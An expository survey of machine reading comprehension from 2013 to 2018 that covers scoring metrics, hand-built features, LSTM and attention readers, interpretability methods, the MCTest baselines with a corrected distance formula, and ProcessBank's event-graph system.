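# Question answering from hand-built features to neural readers, 2013 to 2018: what changed and what stayed hard to inspect

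## The task, the two kinds of system, and what it means to inspect one

Reading comprehension is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. A program receives a passage and a question about it, and must return the answer. Researchers give programs this task for the same reason teachers give it to pupils, to find out whether they have understood the text. In 2013 the best-performing programs were small models whose designers decided by hand which properties of the text to measure. By 2018 they were large neural networks that learned their own representations of the text from examples. Scores rose a great deal, but it became harder to find out why a program had given a particular answer.

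In the Stanford dissertation *Neural Reading Comprehension and Beyond*, Chen (2018) writes the task as a function f: (p, q) → a, which takes a passage p and a question q and returns an answer a. A reader here is any system that computes such a function. Researchers collect passages with questions and correct answers, and a training procedure searches for a function that reproduces those answers, in the hope that it will also work on new passages.

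The task is much older than 2013. Lehnert's *The Process of Question Answering* (1977) presented QUALM, a program that was also a theory of question answering, modelled on how human memory is organised. QUALM relied on hand-coded scripts. According to Chen, it was hard to extend to broader subjects, and most researchers then left the problem alone through the 1980s and 1990s. Interest revived in 1999 with *Deep Read*, by Hirschman, Light and colleagues, which assembled 60 stories for development and 60 for testing, all at a third to sixth grade level. Its system treated each sentence as an unordered bag of words and looked for overlap with the question, helped by tools that strip word endings and spot names. A year later, Quarc used hand-written rules for the same job. These programs only had to pick out the sentence that held the answer, and they did so correctly for 30 to 40% of questions.

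### Answer formats and scores

In a multiple-choice question, the reader picks an answer from a short list. In one story from MCTest, a 2013 dataset, a cowgirl smokes a cigarette outside a mall and then goes in to buy boots. The question is what she did before buying them, and the options are that she ate an orange, ate a strawberry, called her friend or smoked a cigarette.

A cloze question is a sentence with a word or name missing. *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a set of news articles: "producer X will not press charges against ent212, his lawyer says". X marks the gap, and the right answer is ent193. Codes such as these replace names so that a reader cannot fill the gap from general knowledge of the news.

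In other datasets, the answer is a span, a run of consecutive words in the passage. For example, SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, includes the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", whose answer is the single word "gravity". A passage of n words contains n(n+1)/2 spans, so a SQuAD passage of average length (some 134 words and punctuation marks) contains about 9,000, which leaves far more room for error than a list of four options. Chen lists free text as a further format, but found no agreement on how to score it.

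For multiple-choice and cloze questions the score is simply accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Spans need something finer, because two people can mark slightly different stretches of text and both be right. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, the paper that released the dataset, defined two measures, both of which ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives credit for partial overlap. It combines precision, the share of the predicted words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference words that are in the prediction:

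F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a near miss from the same paper, the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and the prediction is "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match is 0. Scoring ignores "the", so the prediction has four words, two of which are in the reference, and precision is 2/4 = 0.5. Both reference words appear in the prediction, so recall is 2/2 = 1. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. A system's F1 is the average over all questions.

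Such disagreements are common. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against other people's, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. Most mismatches were over inessential words at the edge of the span. A system with an exact match of 77% may therefore be doing about as well as a person.

### Feature-based systems

A feature is a number that measures some property of a passage, a question and a candidate answer. A person chooses which features to give the model. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products for each candidate, and returns the candidate with the highest total.

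The question about precipitation can serve as an illustration. One sentence of the passage describes water vapor that "falls under gravity", and the next gives the main forms of precipitation as "drizzle, rain, sleet, snow, graupel and hail". Suppose the model has three features, with weights invented for the example, and must choose between "gravity" and "graupel":

| Feature | Weight | "gravity" | "graupel" |
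|---|---|---|---|
| Question words found in the candidate's sentence | 1.0 | 2 | 1 |
| Distance in words to the nearest question word | −0.2 | 2 | 6 |
| Question contains "cause" and "under" stands next to the candidate | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

"Gravity" scores 2 × 1.0 − 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.4. "Graupel" scores 1 × 1.0 − 6 × 0.2 + 0 = −0.2. The model returns "gravity", and anyone can see how much each feature added. Training finds weights that put the correct answer above the other candidates on as many examples as possible. Some feature-based systems replace the weighted sum with decision trees or add rules, but people still design the inputs.

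The last feature in the table is an indicator, which is 1 when a particular combination of words occurs and 0 otherwise. Indicators are precise but very rarely useful. In an example from Chen, the question is "How many individual libraries make up the main school library?", and the passage describes the Harvard Library as "comprising 79 individual libraries". To connect the two, a model needs an indicator for "comprising" in the passage together with "make" followed by "up" in the question. There may be only one training example with exactly those words, or none. Even if indicators are limited to pairs of single words, a vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 100 million of them, and most occur in too few examples for training to set their weights well. The model also treats "comprising" with "make up" and "consisting of" with "make up" as unrelated features, so a weight learned for the first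 doesn't help with the second.

### Neural readers

Word vectors address this problem by representing each word as a list of a few hundred learned numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts. Researchers compute these vectors from large amounts of ordinary text, on the assumption that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. A model that instead gives every word its own slot treats "car" and "vehicle" as no more alike than "car" and "Tuesday". If the vectors for "comprising" and "consisting" are similar, most of what a network learns about one word carries over to the other, even if the second never appeared in a training question.

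A vector for a single word contains nothing about its neighbours in the sentence. Many readers of the period therefore passed the vectors through an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads words in order and keeps a running memory. At each word it computes new content for the memory and three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. One gate sets how much old memory to keep, another how much new content to add, and the last how much of the result to pass on. Suppose one memory cell holds 0.8, the new content is 0.4, and the three gates are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. The cell becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.92. The tanh function then squeezes this value into the range from −1 to 1, which gives 0.73, and multiplying by the last gate gives an output of 0.36. A real LSTM does this for a hundred or more cells at once. Readers commonly ran one LSTM from left to right and another from right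 to left and joined their outputs, so that each word's new vector reflected the words on both sides.

Attention sets how much each of these vectors counts for the question. For example, the three words "falls under gravity" might have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), shortened here to two numbers each, and the question might have the vector (1, 0). In the simplest version, the network scores each word by multiplying the matching entries of its vector and the question's vector and adding the products. The scores are 1, 0 and 2. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

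| Word | Vector | Score | e to the power of the score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| under | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| gravity | (2, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |

The weights are never negative and sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the three vectors, 0.24 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.67 × (2, 1), or about (1.58, 0.76). Later layers use this average to choose an answer.

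In a real reader, the vector at "gravity" has already passed through the LSTM, so it also carries information from "falls" and "under". A large weight at one position, like the one for "gravity" in the last column, therefore does not show that the word at that position mattered most.

In end-to-end training, an optimisation procedure sets the numbers in these components, called parameters. It adjusts them all together, in small steps that make the correct answers in the training examples more probable. Researchers no longer have to invent features, but they also lose the list of named quantities that made the earlier calculation easy to follow.

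### Five ways to inspect a reader

Test scores depend only on the answers a system returns. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that people ask for an interpretation when these scores don't measure something they care about, such as whether a model will still work when conditions change. At the end of 2018, Chen wrote that work on reading comprehension had still mostly ignored interpretability. Researchers did have several methods for inspecting a system, each suited to different questions.

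**Reading the weights** suits linear classifiers, as in the table for "gravity" and "graupel", but even there a weight depends on which other features are in the model. In Lipton's example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Nobody can take in a very large set of weights at once, and a weight on a heavily engineered feature may have no plain meaning, whereas neural networks at least start from the words themselves. Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks.

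**Reading an intermediate structure** means looking at something the system produces on the way to its answer, such as a graph of events, a set of attention weights or a list of supporting sentences. How much this reveals depends on how the system uses the structure. If a program computes the answer only by querying the graph, a mistake in the graph explains a mistake in the answer. But if a network produces the structure and can also reach the answer without it, the structure may not explain the answer.

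**Ablation** removes one part of a system or its input and measures the change in results. The change is an average over a whole test set, so it can show that a group of features matters in general without explaining any single answer. Ablation can also understate the value of overlapping parts, because when two features carry much the same information, removing either one changes the results little.

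**Attribution** gives each input word a score for its contribution to one answer. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it relative to a baseline, a neutral input that stands for the absence of information. For a linear classifier with a baseline of zeros, the attributions are the products of weight and feature value, so the 2.4 for "gravity" splits into 2.0, −0.4 and 0.8. For a network, the nearest equivalent to a weight is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. But the gradient can miss an input's contribution entirely. Suppose the output rises in step with x from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no attribution, although x alone moved the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, the method proposed in the paper, adds up gradients along the path from the baseline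 to the input. It gives x an attribution of 1, and its attributions always sum to the total change in the output between baseline and input.

**Altering the input** needs no access to the inside of the system. The investigator changes the passage or the question and checks whether the answer changes or stays the same as it should. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) combined this with attribution on a network that answers questions about pictures. Asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, the network correctly answered "very". Attribution put most of the credit on a few words such as "how" and "bricks". When the researchers replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", the answer was still "very", which showed that the key word in the question made no difference, even though the original answer was correct. Such results need some care,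 since an odd enough input may confuse a network merely because nothing like it occurred in training.

### Convincing and faithful explanations

An explanation of a model's answer is faithful if it describes what the model computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) made a similar distinction between descriptive and persuasive explanations, and warned that tuning explanations to people's preferences could build human bias into them.

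*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses an invented case to show that an explanation can help users without reflecting how the system produced its answer. The system highlights words in the text to explain its answers, choosing random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because a sensible-looking highlight signals a correct answer. A study that measured only how much the highlights helped would rate them a success, even though the highlighted words had no part in producing any answer.

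In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps that supposedly mark the parts of an image that drove a network's decision. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some methods still produced practically the same heatmap. These maps followed the outlines of objects, much as a simple edge detector does, so they looked right whatever the network computed. Integrated gradients did better by one numerical measure, but its maps also still looked much like the originals. The experiment used images and does not settle how such methods behave on text, but it does show that a heatmap's visual appeal is not evidence that it explains the network's decision. *HIVE* (2021), a study of explanations for image models, also supports this conclusion, because its participants found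 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A better test is erasure: deleting the words that an explanation ranks highest should change the answer, and deleting those it ranks lowest should not. They also expect every method to fail on some inputs, since any explanation simplifies the computation, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes-or-no verdict. This seems the more useful standard for neural readers, since an explanation may be faithful for one kind of question and not for another. Some later work still uses human judges, but gives them a measurement to assess. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, reports work in which people judge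 whether the measured effect of a component inside a language model fits its description.

### The cases by date

The scores below are those Chen reports. F1 is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Date | Case | System or test | Score | What an observer can examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | MCTest | Word-overlap rules, later feature-based models | Accuracy 63%, later about 70% | Rules and features |
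| 2014 | ProcessBank | Prediction of a graph of events, then a query on it | Accuracy 66.7% | The graph |
| 2015–2016 | CNN/Daily Mail | Feature-based ranker and attention network | Accuracy on CNN 67.9% and 72.7% | Features; attention weights |
| 2016 | SQuAD, first model | Linear classifier | F1 51.0 | Weights; ablation |
| 2016–2017 | SQuAD, neural readers | Match-LSTM, BiDAF and the DrQA reader | F1 73.7, 77.3 and 79.0 | Attention weights; ablation |
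| 2017–2019 | Attention weights as explanations | Test of faithfulness | None | Whether the weights account for the answer |
| 2017 | Distracting sentences | Altered SQuAD passages | Average falls from 75.4 to 36.4 | Changes in the answer |
| 2018 | Words the readers relied on | Attribution and altered questions | None | Contribution of each word |
| 2018 | HotpotQA | Questions that need several documents | F1 59.0 (people 91.4) | Sentences named as evidence |
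| 2018 | BERT | Network trained first on unlabelled text | F1 on SQuAD 91.8 (people 91.2) | Attention weights; altered inputs |

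## MCTest: word-overlap rules and linguistic features on 660 stories

MCTest is a collection of 660 short children's stories, each with four multiple-choice questions. Most systems built for it between 2013 and 2016 used rules or hand-designed features. The simplest systems can be written in a few lines, and anyone can work out their answers by hand. Several of the first neural networks tried on MCTest did worse than these simple systems.

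### Collecting the stories

In *MCTest*, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to write the stories and questions. A worker wrote a fictional story of 150 to 300 words for a child in grade school, on any suitable subject, and four questions with four answer choices each. As the worker typed, a program marked in red any word that wasn't on a list of about 8,000 words a seven-year-old is likely to know. The limited vocabulary reduced the general knowledge a system would need, and because the stories were fictional, no encyclopedia contained the answers. Writing and checking together cost about $4 a story.

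Workers also had to mark at least two of their four questions as needing several sentences of the story. A program that matches words can often answer a question by finding the one sentence that resembles it. Richardson and colleagues hoped that multi-sentence questions would require some inference, though they accepted that sophisticated word matching might still answer them. The marks were only the writers' opinions and turned out to be unreliable. Narasimhan and Barzilay (2015), in *Machine Comprehension with Discourse Relations*, had annotators pick out the relevant sentences for the 240 test questions of MC160, the smaller of the dataset's two parts. The annotators picked a single sentence for 146 questions, but the writers had marked only 112 as needing just one.

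The two parts of MCTest, MC160 and MC500, differ mainly in quality control. The researchers built MC160 first, reading all 160 stories and correcting 66% of them. For MC500's 500 stories, they replaced most of this work with a grammar test for the writers and a second round in which ten other workers rated each story and answered its questions. When the researchers graded 20 stories without knowing their origin, those by writers who had passed the grammar test averaged 4.3 out of 5, and the others averaged 3.2.

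MC500 also has a rule against giveaways. If only one of the four answers occurs in the story, it is probably the right one, so writers for MC500 had to choose a correct answer that was absent from the story or make sure that at least two of the wrong answers also occurred there. Raters did about equally well on the two parts, correctly answering 97.7% of the corrected MC160 questions and 96.9% of the MC500 ones. Programs generally did worse on MC500, which Smith, Greco and colleagues (2015) attribute to the giveaway rule in *A Strong Lexical Matching Method for the Machine Comprehension Test*.

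### Two rules that count words

Richardson and colleagues wrote two short rules as a baseline, a simple system for others to beat. The sliding window scores a candidate answer in four steps:

1. Collect the distinct words of the question and the candidate answer in a set S.
2. Give each word of the story the weight ln(1 + 1/c), where c is the number of times it occurs in the story. Rare words thus weigh more than common ones.
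3. Move a window with as many words as S along the story, one word at a time. At each position, add up the weights of the words inside it that belong to S.
4. Take the highest total as the answer's score.

In the paper's sample story, James the Turtle misbehaves in a grocery store and a restaurant. One question is what he pulled off the shelves in the store. With the answer "pudding", S has 12 words, and the best window lies over the sentence "He went to the grocery store and pulled all the pudding off the shelves". "Grocery", "store", "pudding", "off" and "shelves" each occur once in the story, so each weighs ln 2, or 0.693. "The" occurs eight times in the story and weighs 0.118, and the window contains it three times. The total is 5 × 0.693 + 3 × 0.118 = 3.82. For the answer "fries", the same window is best, but "pudding" no longer counts, so the total falls to 3.13. "Pulled" counts for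 neither answer, because the question has "pull" and only exact matches count.

A window cannot link words that are further apart than its length, so the MCTest paper adds a rule based on distance. The rule ignores stop words (very common words such as "the" and "off") and finds the question word and the answer word closest together in the story. The penalty subtracted from the window score is the distance between them in words, divided by one less than the number of words in the story. If the question or the answer has no word in the story other than stop words, the penalty is 1. In the 166-word turtle story, "pudding" is three words from "shelves", a penalty of 3/165 = 0.018, while "fries" is 18 words from it, a penalty of 0.109. "Pudding" scores higher, 3.80 to 3.02.

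The rules fail on the question of what James did after he ordered the fries. The right answer is that he went home without paying. Its best window contains "ordered", "fries", "he" and "home", and scores 2.21. The wrong answer "made up his mind to be a better turtle" scores 5.01 because all nine of its words appear together in the last sentence of the story. A long answer copied from the text has an advantage whatever the question is. The rules also need a short list of options. On SQuAD, where each passage has thousands of possible spans, Rajpurkar and colleagues got an F1 of only about 20 from them.

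### A mistake in the published formula

The dataset's official results page, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, corrects the paper's distance rule. The paper bases the penalty on the smallest distance between any question word and any answer word. The correct version averages the distance from each question word to its nearest answer word. The table shows both versions applied to the two questions about James.

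| Question | Answer | Window score | Penalty as published | Penalty as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did he pull off the shelves? | pudding (right) | 3.82 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| | fries | 3.13 | 0.109 | 0.136 |
| What did he do after he ordered the fries? | went home without paying (right) | 2.21 | 0.042 | 0.061 |
| | made up his mind to be a better turtle | 5.01 | 0.012 | 0.150 |

In the story's last sentence, "James" stands two words before "made", so for the second question the published formula assigns the smaller penalty to the wrong answer. "Ordered" and "fries", the words that matter most in the question, are 38 and 34 words away from the nearest word of that answer. The average includes these distances and assigns the smaller penalty to the right answer. The right answer still scores lower overall, because its window score is 2.80 lower and penalties of this size cannot make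 up the difference.

On the MC500 development stories, a weight of 11 also combined the two scores better than a weight of 1. If this weight multiplies the penalty, as seems likely given how small the penalties are, the wrong answer still scores higher, at 3.37 to 1.55. With the averaged distance, the new weight and partial credit for ties, the accuracy of the combined rules on the MC500 test questions rose from 56.67% to 59.93%. Since all three changed together, the effect of the correction alone is unclear.

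The algorithm is short enough that working through one example by hand exposes this error, but that advantage depends on someone doing it. *DREAM* (2019), a paper on questions about dialogues, still defined the MCTest baseline using the minimum years after the correction.

### Adding linguistic analysis

Richardson and colleagues also tried an existing program for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether a text implies a statement. They turned each question and answer into a statement, such as "James pulled pudding off of the shelves in the grocery store", and chose the one that the program rated most likely to follow from the story. Alone, this worked about as well as the sliding window. Combined with the two rules, it reached 63.33% on MC500, the baseline that later systems tried to improve on.

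Of the later systems, the one by Smith and colleagues stayed closest to the original rules. They ran the window at every length from 2 to 30 words and summed the scores, so that both tight phrases and looser groupings counted. They also used coreference resolution (working out which words refer to the same person or thing) to replace words such as "she" with the character's name. This helped with questions about who, which or where but made no consistent difference to "why" questions, so they applied it selectively. For a question like "What did James not eat for dinner?" they inverted the word scores, since the right answer may be the one with the least support in the story. Negation remained a weak point. With the entailment program added, their system correctly answered 34% of the 29 negated questions in the MC500 test set, against 81% of the 62 "why" questions.

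Narasimhan and Barzilay tried to model how sentences relate to one another. In one story, Sally puts on her shoes and then goes outside to walk. To say why she put them on, a system has to connect the two sentences. Their model assigns a probability to each combination of an answer a, two sentences z₁ and z₂, and a relation r between them, given the question q:

P(a, r, z₁, z₂ | q) = P(z₁ | q) × P(r | q) × P(z₂ | z₁, r, q) × P(a | z₁, z₂, r, q)

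The relation is causal, temporal, explanatory or "other". Training examples mark only the right answers, so the model treats the sentences and the relation as hidden variables. To score an answer, it adds up the probabilities of all combinations of that answer, a relation and two sentences at most four apart.

An observer can inspect this model more closely than the sliding window, by looking up which sentences and relation the model gives the highest probability. There is little evidence that these relations are right or that they matter much. People labelled the relations in 103 pairs of sentences, and the model's first choice agreed with them 51% of the time. Always choosing "other" would have done slightly better, since people gave that label to 54 of the pairs. On MC500, a version of the model with a single sentence and no relations scored 63.58%, against 63.75% for the full model, a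 difference of about one question out of 600. The relations may have helped more on MC160, where the full model scored 73.23% and a version with two sentences but no relations scored 72.29%. Taking the relations from a ready-made discourse parser instead lowered accuracy slightly, probably because the parser labelled 77% of the sentence pairs as "elaboration", which did little to distinguish them.

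*Learning Answer-Entailing Structures for Machine Comprehension* (Sachan, Dubey and colleagues, 2015) treated the whole connection between story and answer as hidden. *A Parallel-Hierarchical Model for Machine Comprehension on Sparse Data* (Trischler, Ye and colleagues, 2016) describes the method as combining the question and answer into a statement, then searching for the best alignment between this statement and snippets of the story. The snippets can come from different sentences, joined by links between mentions of the same person or event. Outside databases help match different words with related meanings.

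They train with a max-margin method, which requires the right answer to outscore every wrong one by a fixed margin. Suppose the right answer scores 2.4, the best wrong answer scores 1.9, and the margin is 1. The loss is then 1.9 + 1 − 2.4 = 0.5, and training changes the weights to reduce it. The loss on that example is zero once the right answer leads by at least 1.

Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2015), in *Machine Comprehension with Syntax, Frames, and Semantics*, used max-margin training too, with a linear model of just 29 features. For each answer, the model computes a weighted sum for every sentence in the story and keeps the highest. Five features come from word overlap and distance, and the other 24 compare the grammar and meaning of the sentences:

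- Twelve features use frame semantics, which sorts words by the kind of situation they describe and labels the participants. "Pulled" in the turtle story belongs to a frame for causing motion, with roles such as agent and theme. The features count frames and roles that a story sentence shares with the question or the answer.
- Twelve use syntax. Hand-written rules turn the question and the answer "pudding" into "James pull pudding off", and the features count grammatical links, such as "James" as the subject of "pull", that also occur in the story sentence.

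Many of these features use word vectors and coreference to match words that aren't identical. With the vectors, for instance, the system could connect "noodle" in a question with "spaghetti" in the story.

With 29 weights, the model is still small enough to read, but its inputs are harder to interpret than a count of shared words. In the paper's own example, the frame parser labels the grocery store's "shelves" as natural features, presumably the kind found on a coast. Reading the weights alone would not reveal this error. The word vectors are also hard to inspect, because a similarity score between two lists of 300 numbers does not show why the score is high or low.

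### Scores and ablations

These are the accuracies on the official results page, in percent:

| System | Main idea | MC500 | MC160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Weighted word overlap | 54.28 | 58.26 |
| Entailment program | Does the story imply the statement? | 55.01 | 57.92 |
| Sliding window and distance | Overlap, minus a penalty | 59.93 | 68.02 |
| Both rules and entailment | Weighted combination | 63.33 | 69.27 |
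| Narasimhan and Barzilay | Hidden relations between sentences | 63.75 | 73.23 |
| Smith and colleagues | Many windows, question types, coreference, entailment | 65.96 | 74.27 |
| Sachan and colleagues | Hidden alignment of story and answer | 67.83 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Syntax, frames, word vectors, coreference | 69.94 | 75.27 |

Random guessing would give 25%. The MC500 test set has 600 questions, so one percentage point is six questions. Gaps of a point or two between neighbouring rows could be chance, but the rise of more than 15 points from the top row to the bottom is far too large to be.

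Wang and colleagues ran an ablation of their feature groups on 200 development stories.

| Removed | Accuracy (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.87 | – |
| Word overlap | 58.46 | 11.41 |
| Distance | 65.89 | 3.98 |
| Word overlap and distance | 54.19 | 15.68 |
| Syntax | 67.64 | 2.23 |
| Frames | 67.89 | 1.98 |
| Word vectors | 68.28 | 1.59 |
| Coreference | 68.43 | 1.44 |
| Rule for negated questions | 68.72 | 1.15 |

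Five surface features account for almost 16 points, while no kind of linguistic analysis accounts for much more than two. Syntax and frames overlap, so removing one at a time may understate their combined contribution. The researchers also used these development stories to choose the features, which may slightly inflate the full set's score. It still seems safe to conclude that simple similarity answers a large share of MCTest questions. Smith and colleagues also found small gains from linguistic processing on their training and development questions from MC500, where coreference added 1.36 points, matching word stems 0.50 and handling negation 0.36.

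The questions marked as needing several sentences were less difficult for such methods than Richardson and colleagues had hoped. The model by Wang and colleagues uses only one sentence to support each answer, but it got 67.94% of those questions right, against 72.05% of the rest. Part of the reason is that the marks were unreliable, but a single sentence can also be enough to tell the right option from three wrong ones. Wang and colleagues list failures of a different kind. In one story, Ashley wakes up on a Friday with her birthday "only a day away". The model had no feature that could add a day, and it answered that her birthday was on Friday.

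### Neural networks on a small dataset

Yin, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Attention-Based Convolutional Neural Network for Machine Comprehension*, tried to avoid manually designed features. A convolutional network applies the same weights to every group of neighbouring words, turning each group into a vector. It then keeps the largest value at each position across these vectors, so an informative phrase can affect the result wherever it appears in the sentence. The best version takes the story and a statement made from the question and answer. It compares the statement's vector with that of every sentence in the story and keeps the most similar one. It does the same with pairs of neighbouring sentences, keeping the top three, and merges the results.

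This network scored 52.9% on MC500. Yin and colleagues also trained two existing neural systems on the stories. The Attentive Reader scored 41.9% and the Neural Reasoner 45.6%. Yin and colleagues rightly described their network's result as a large improvement on earlier deep learning, but all three systems scored below the sliding window, which got 54.28% with no trained parameters.

Yin and colleagues show the attention values for one statement, "Grandpa answered the door because Jimmy knocked". The single sentence with the highest value is the one in which Grandpa answers the door. The highest-valued pair of sentences also includes Jimmy's knock, and a person would choose the same evidence. This example covers only one question, and the network got nearly half of the MC500 test questions wrong. When they replaced their selection of top sentences with the more usual weighted average over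 all sentences, accuracy fell to 46.5%. The attention weights in that version were nearly equal, so an observer could not have used them to identify which sentence mattered.

Yin and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results of the other two systems. Both were designed for answers that name a single person, place or thing, which makes them a poor fit for MCTest. They also have many parameters (hundreds of thousands, according to Trischler and colleagues), while the MC500 training set has only 1,200 questions.

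The network that Trischler and colleagues built is evidence that the number of examples was a large part of the problem. It compares each answer with the story by the overall meaning of a sentence, word by word, and through a sliding window with learned weights. It repeats the comparisons for groups of two and three sentences and combines all the scores. It represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers, computed beforehand from a news collection of 100 billion words. A single matrix that transforms such vectors has 90,000 parameters, but the researchers trained the network on only 1,000 questions about 250 stories.

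The network failed to converge when training started from the usual random numbers, so Trischler and colleagues set the starting values by hand, a technique they call training wheels. They made each matrix an identity matrix, which leaves a vector essentially unchanged, and set the added constants to zero. Before training, the part of the network that handles overall meaning therefore sums the word vectors of a story sentence, sums those of the question and answer, and measures how similar the two sums are. A simple comparison of this kind gets more than 50% of MCTest questions right, about as many as the trained network of Yin and colleagues. In the best version, the matrices for comparing single words stayed at their starting values throughout training.

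The network built by Trischler and colleagues scored 71.00% on MC500, the highest result on the official page. It led the system of Wang and colleagues by only about six questions, and on MC160 it scored lower, 74.58% against 75.27%, so it is fairest to treat the two as equal. They also relied on similar evidence. When Trischler and colleagues removed the word-by-word comparison of whole sentences, the network's accuracy on the test set fell by 6.67 points, more than for any other part. It fell by 4.49 points without the groups of neighbouring sentences, and by only 1 point without the version of the sliding window that follows grammatical structure. The network had trouble with counting and the order of events, as the feature-based systems had. Trischler and colleagues concluded that it imitates reasoning with a heuristic, and that MCTest is almost certainly too small to teach a network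 to reason.

A thousand questions were enough to improve a word comparison that was already sensible, but apparently too few for this network to learn one from random starting values. People supplied the missing knowledge in both kinds of system, either as features or as starting values. The network's word vectors and the features of Wang and colleagues also drew on unlabelled text. Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of the number of examples, because nobody trained the same networks on a much larger set of similar stories.

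Results on a later dataset suggest that unlabelled text could help substantially. *Investigating Prior Knowledge for Challenging Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) applied the sliding window with distance to multiple-choice questions in Chinese, and it scored 43.1%. A neural network designed to match passages with questions and answers scored 49.8%, and BERT, a network pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text, scored 64.5%. The two networks also differ in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap of nearly 15 points.

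## ProcessBank: answers read off a predicted graph of events

Counting shared words was enough to answer more than half of the MCTest questions. In *Modeling Biological Processes for Reading Comprehension*, Berant, Srikumar and colleagues (2014) introduced ProcessBank, a dataset on which they expected such methods to fail. Their system, ProRead, predicts a graph of the events in a paragraph and searches it for the answer. A person can read both the graph and the path that led to the answer.

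### Questions with balanced answers

ProcessBank has 200 paragraphs about biological processes, 148 of them from the textbook *Biology*. A biologist wrote 585 questions about them, each with two possible answers. The two answers to a question had to share about the same number of words with the paragraph, and the questions had to use the paragraph's names for things instead of synonyms. A second annotator checked 326 questions and agreed with the biologist on 98.1% of the answers.

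One paragraph describes part of photosynthesis. Water splits, providing electrons and hydrogen ions and giving off oxygen. Light absorbed by chlorophyll then drives the transfer of the electrons and ions to an acceptor called NADP+. The question is what the splitting of water can lead to, and the options are light absorption and transfer of ions. The paragraph mentions both, but the wrong answer, light absorption, appears closer to the mention of water splitting.

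About 70% of the questions are dependency questions like this one. Another 10% ask for the order of events, and the rest give a statement to mark as true or false. The balancing made the crudest form of word matching ineffective. A baseline that picks the answer with more of its words in the paragraph got 46.7% of the test questions right, slightly worse than guessing.

### Predicting the graph

The graph has two kinds of node. Triggers are words that stand for events, here "split", "absorbed" and "transfer". Arguments are the things involved, such as water, light and ions. An edge from a trigger to an argument gives the argument's role, for example agent or location. An edge between two events u and v has one of these labels:

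- Cause: u starts before v, and if u happens, v happens.
- Enable: u starts before v, and v can happen only if u does.
- Prevent: u starts before v, and if u happens, v does not.
- Super: u is a part of v.
- Same: u and v are two mentions of one event.

The first three also have "or" versions, for cases such as one event leading to either of two others. Because there are so few paragraphs to learn from, ProRead merges all forms of "cause" and "enable" into a single "enable" label, and both forms of "prevent" into another.

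ProRead first finds the triggers with logistic regression, a linear classifier. It labels each content word as an event that happens, an event that does not happen (such as gene flow in "gene flow is blocked"), or no event. The features include the word's dictionary form, its neighbours, its place in the sentence's grammar and whether it appears in a list of biological processes taken from Wikipedia. A second classifier discards phrases unlikely to be arguments. On development data, it removed more than half of the candidates and kept over 99% of the real arguments.

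A linear model then scores every possible label for each remaining pair, including "no relation". Picking the best label for each pair separately could produce an incoherent graph, so ProRead chooses all the labels together, using integer linear programming. This is a method for making many yes-or-no choices so that a weighted sum is as large as possible and certain inequalities hold. ProRead maximises

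Σ b(t, a, A) × y(t, a, A) + Σ c(t₁, t₂, R) × z(t₁, t₂, R)

Here y is 1 if phrase a has role A in event t, and 0 otherwise. Similarly, z is 1 if relation R holds from event t₁ to event t₂. The numbers b and c are the model's scores. Each pair must get exactly one label. If one event enables another, the second cannot also enable the first. Two events that share an argument must be related, and all events must form one connected graph.

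The last constraint can decide the water question. Suppose these are the scores for "enable" minus the scores for "no relation", with numbers invented for the example:

| Possible edge | Score difference |
|---|---|
| absorbed → transfer | 1.2 |
| split → transfer | −0.3 |
| split → absorbed | −1.5 |

Only the first edge has a positive value, so judging each pair separately would leave "split" unconnected. A connected graph of three events needs at least two edges, and the best choice is the first two, which total 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. The edge from "split" to "transfer" is correct, but it is included only because the graph must be connected. Berant and colleagues use this relation to show why the task is hard. The text never states it, and a reader has to realise that the water provides the ions.

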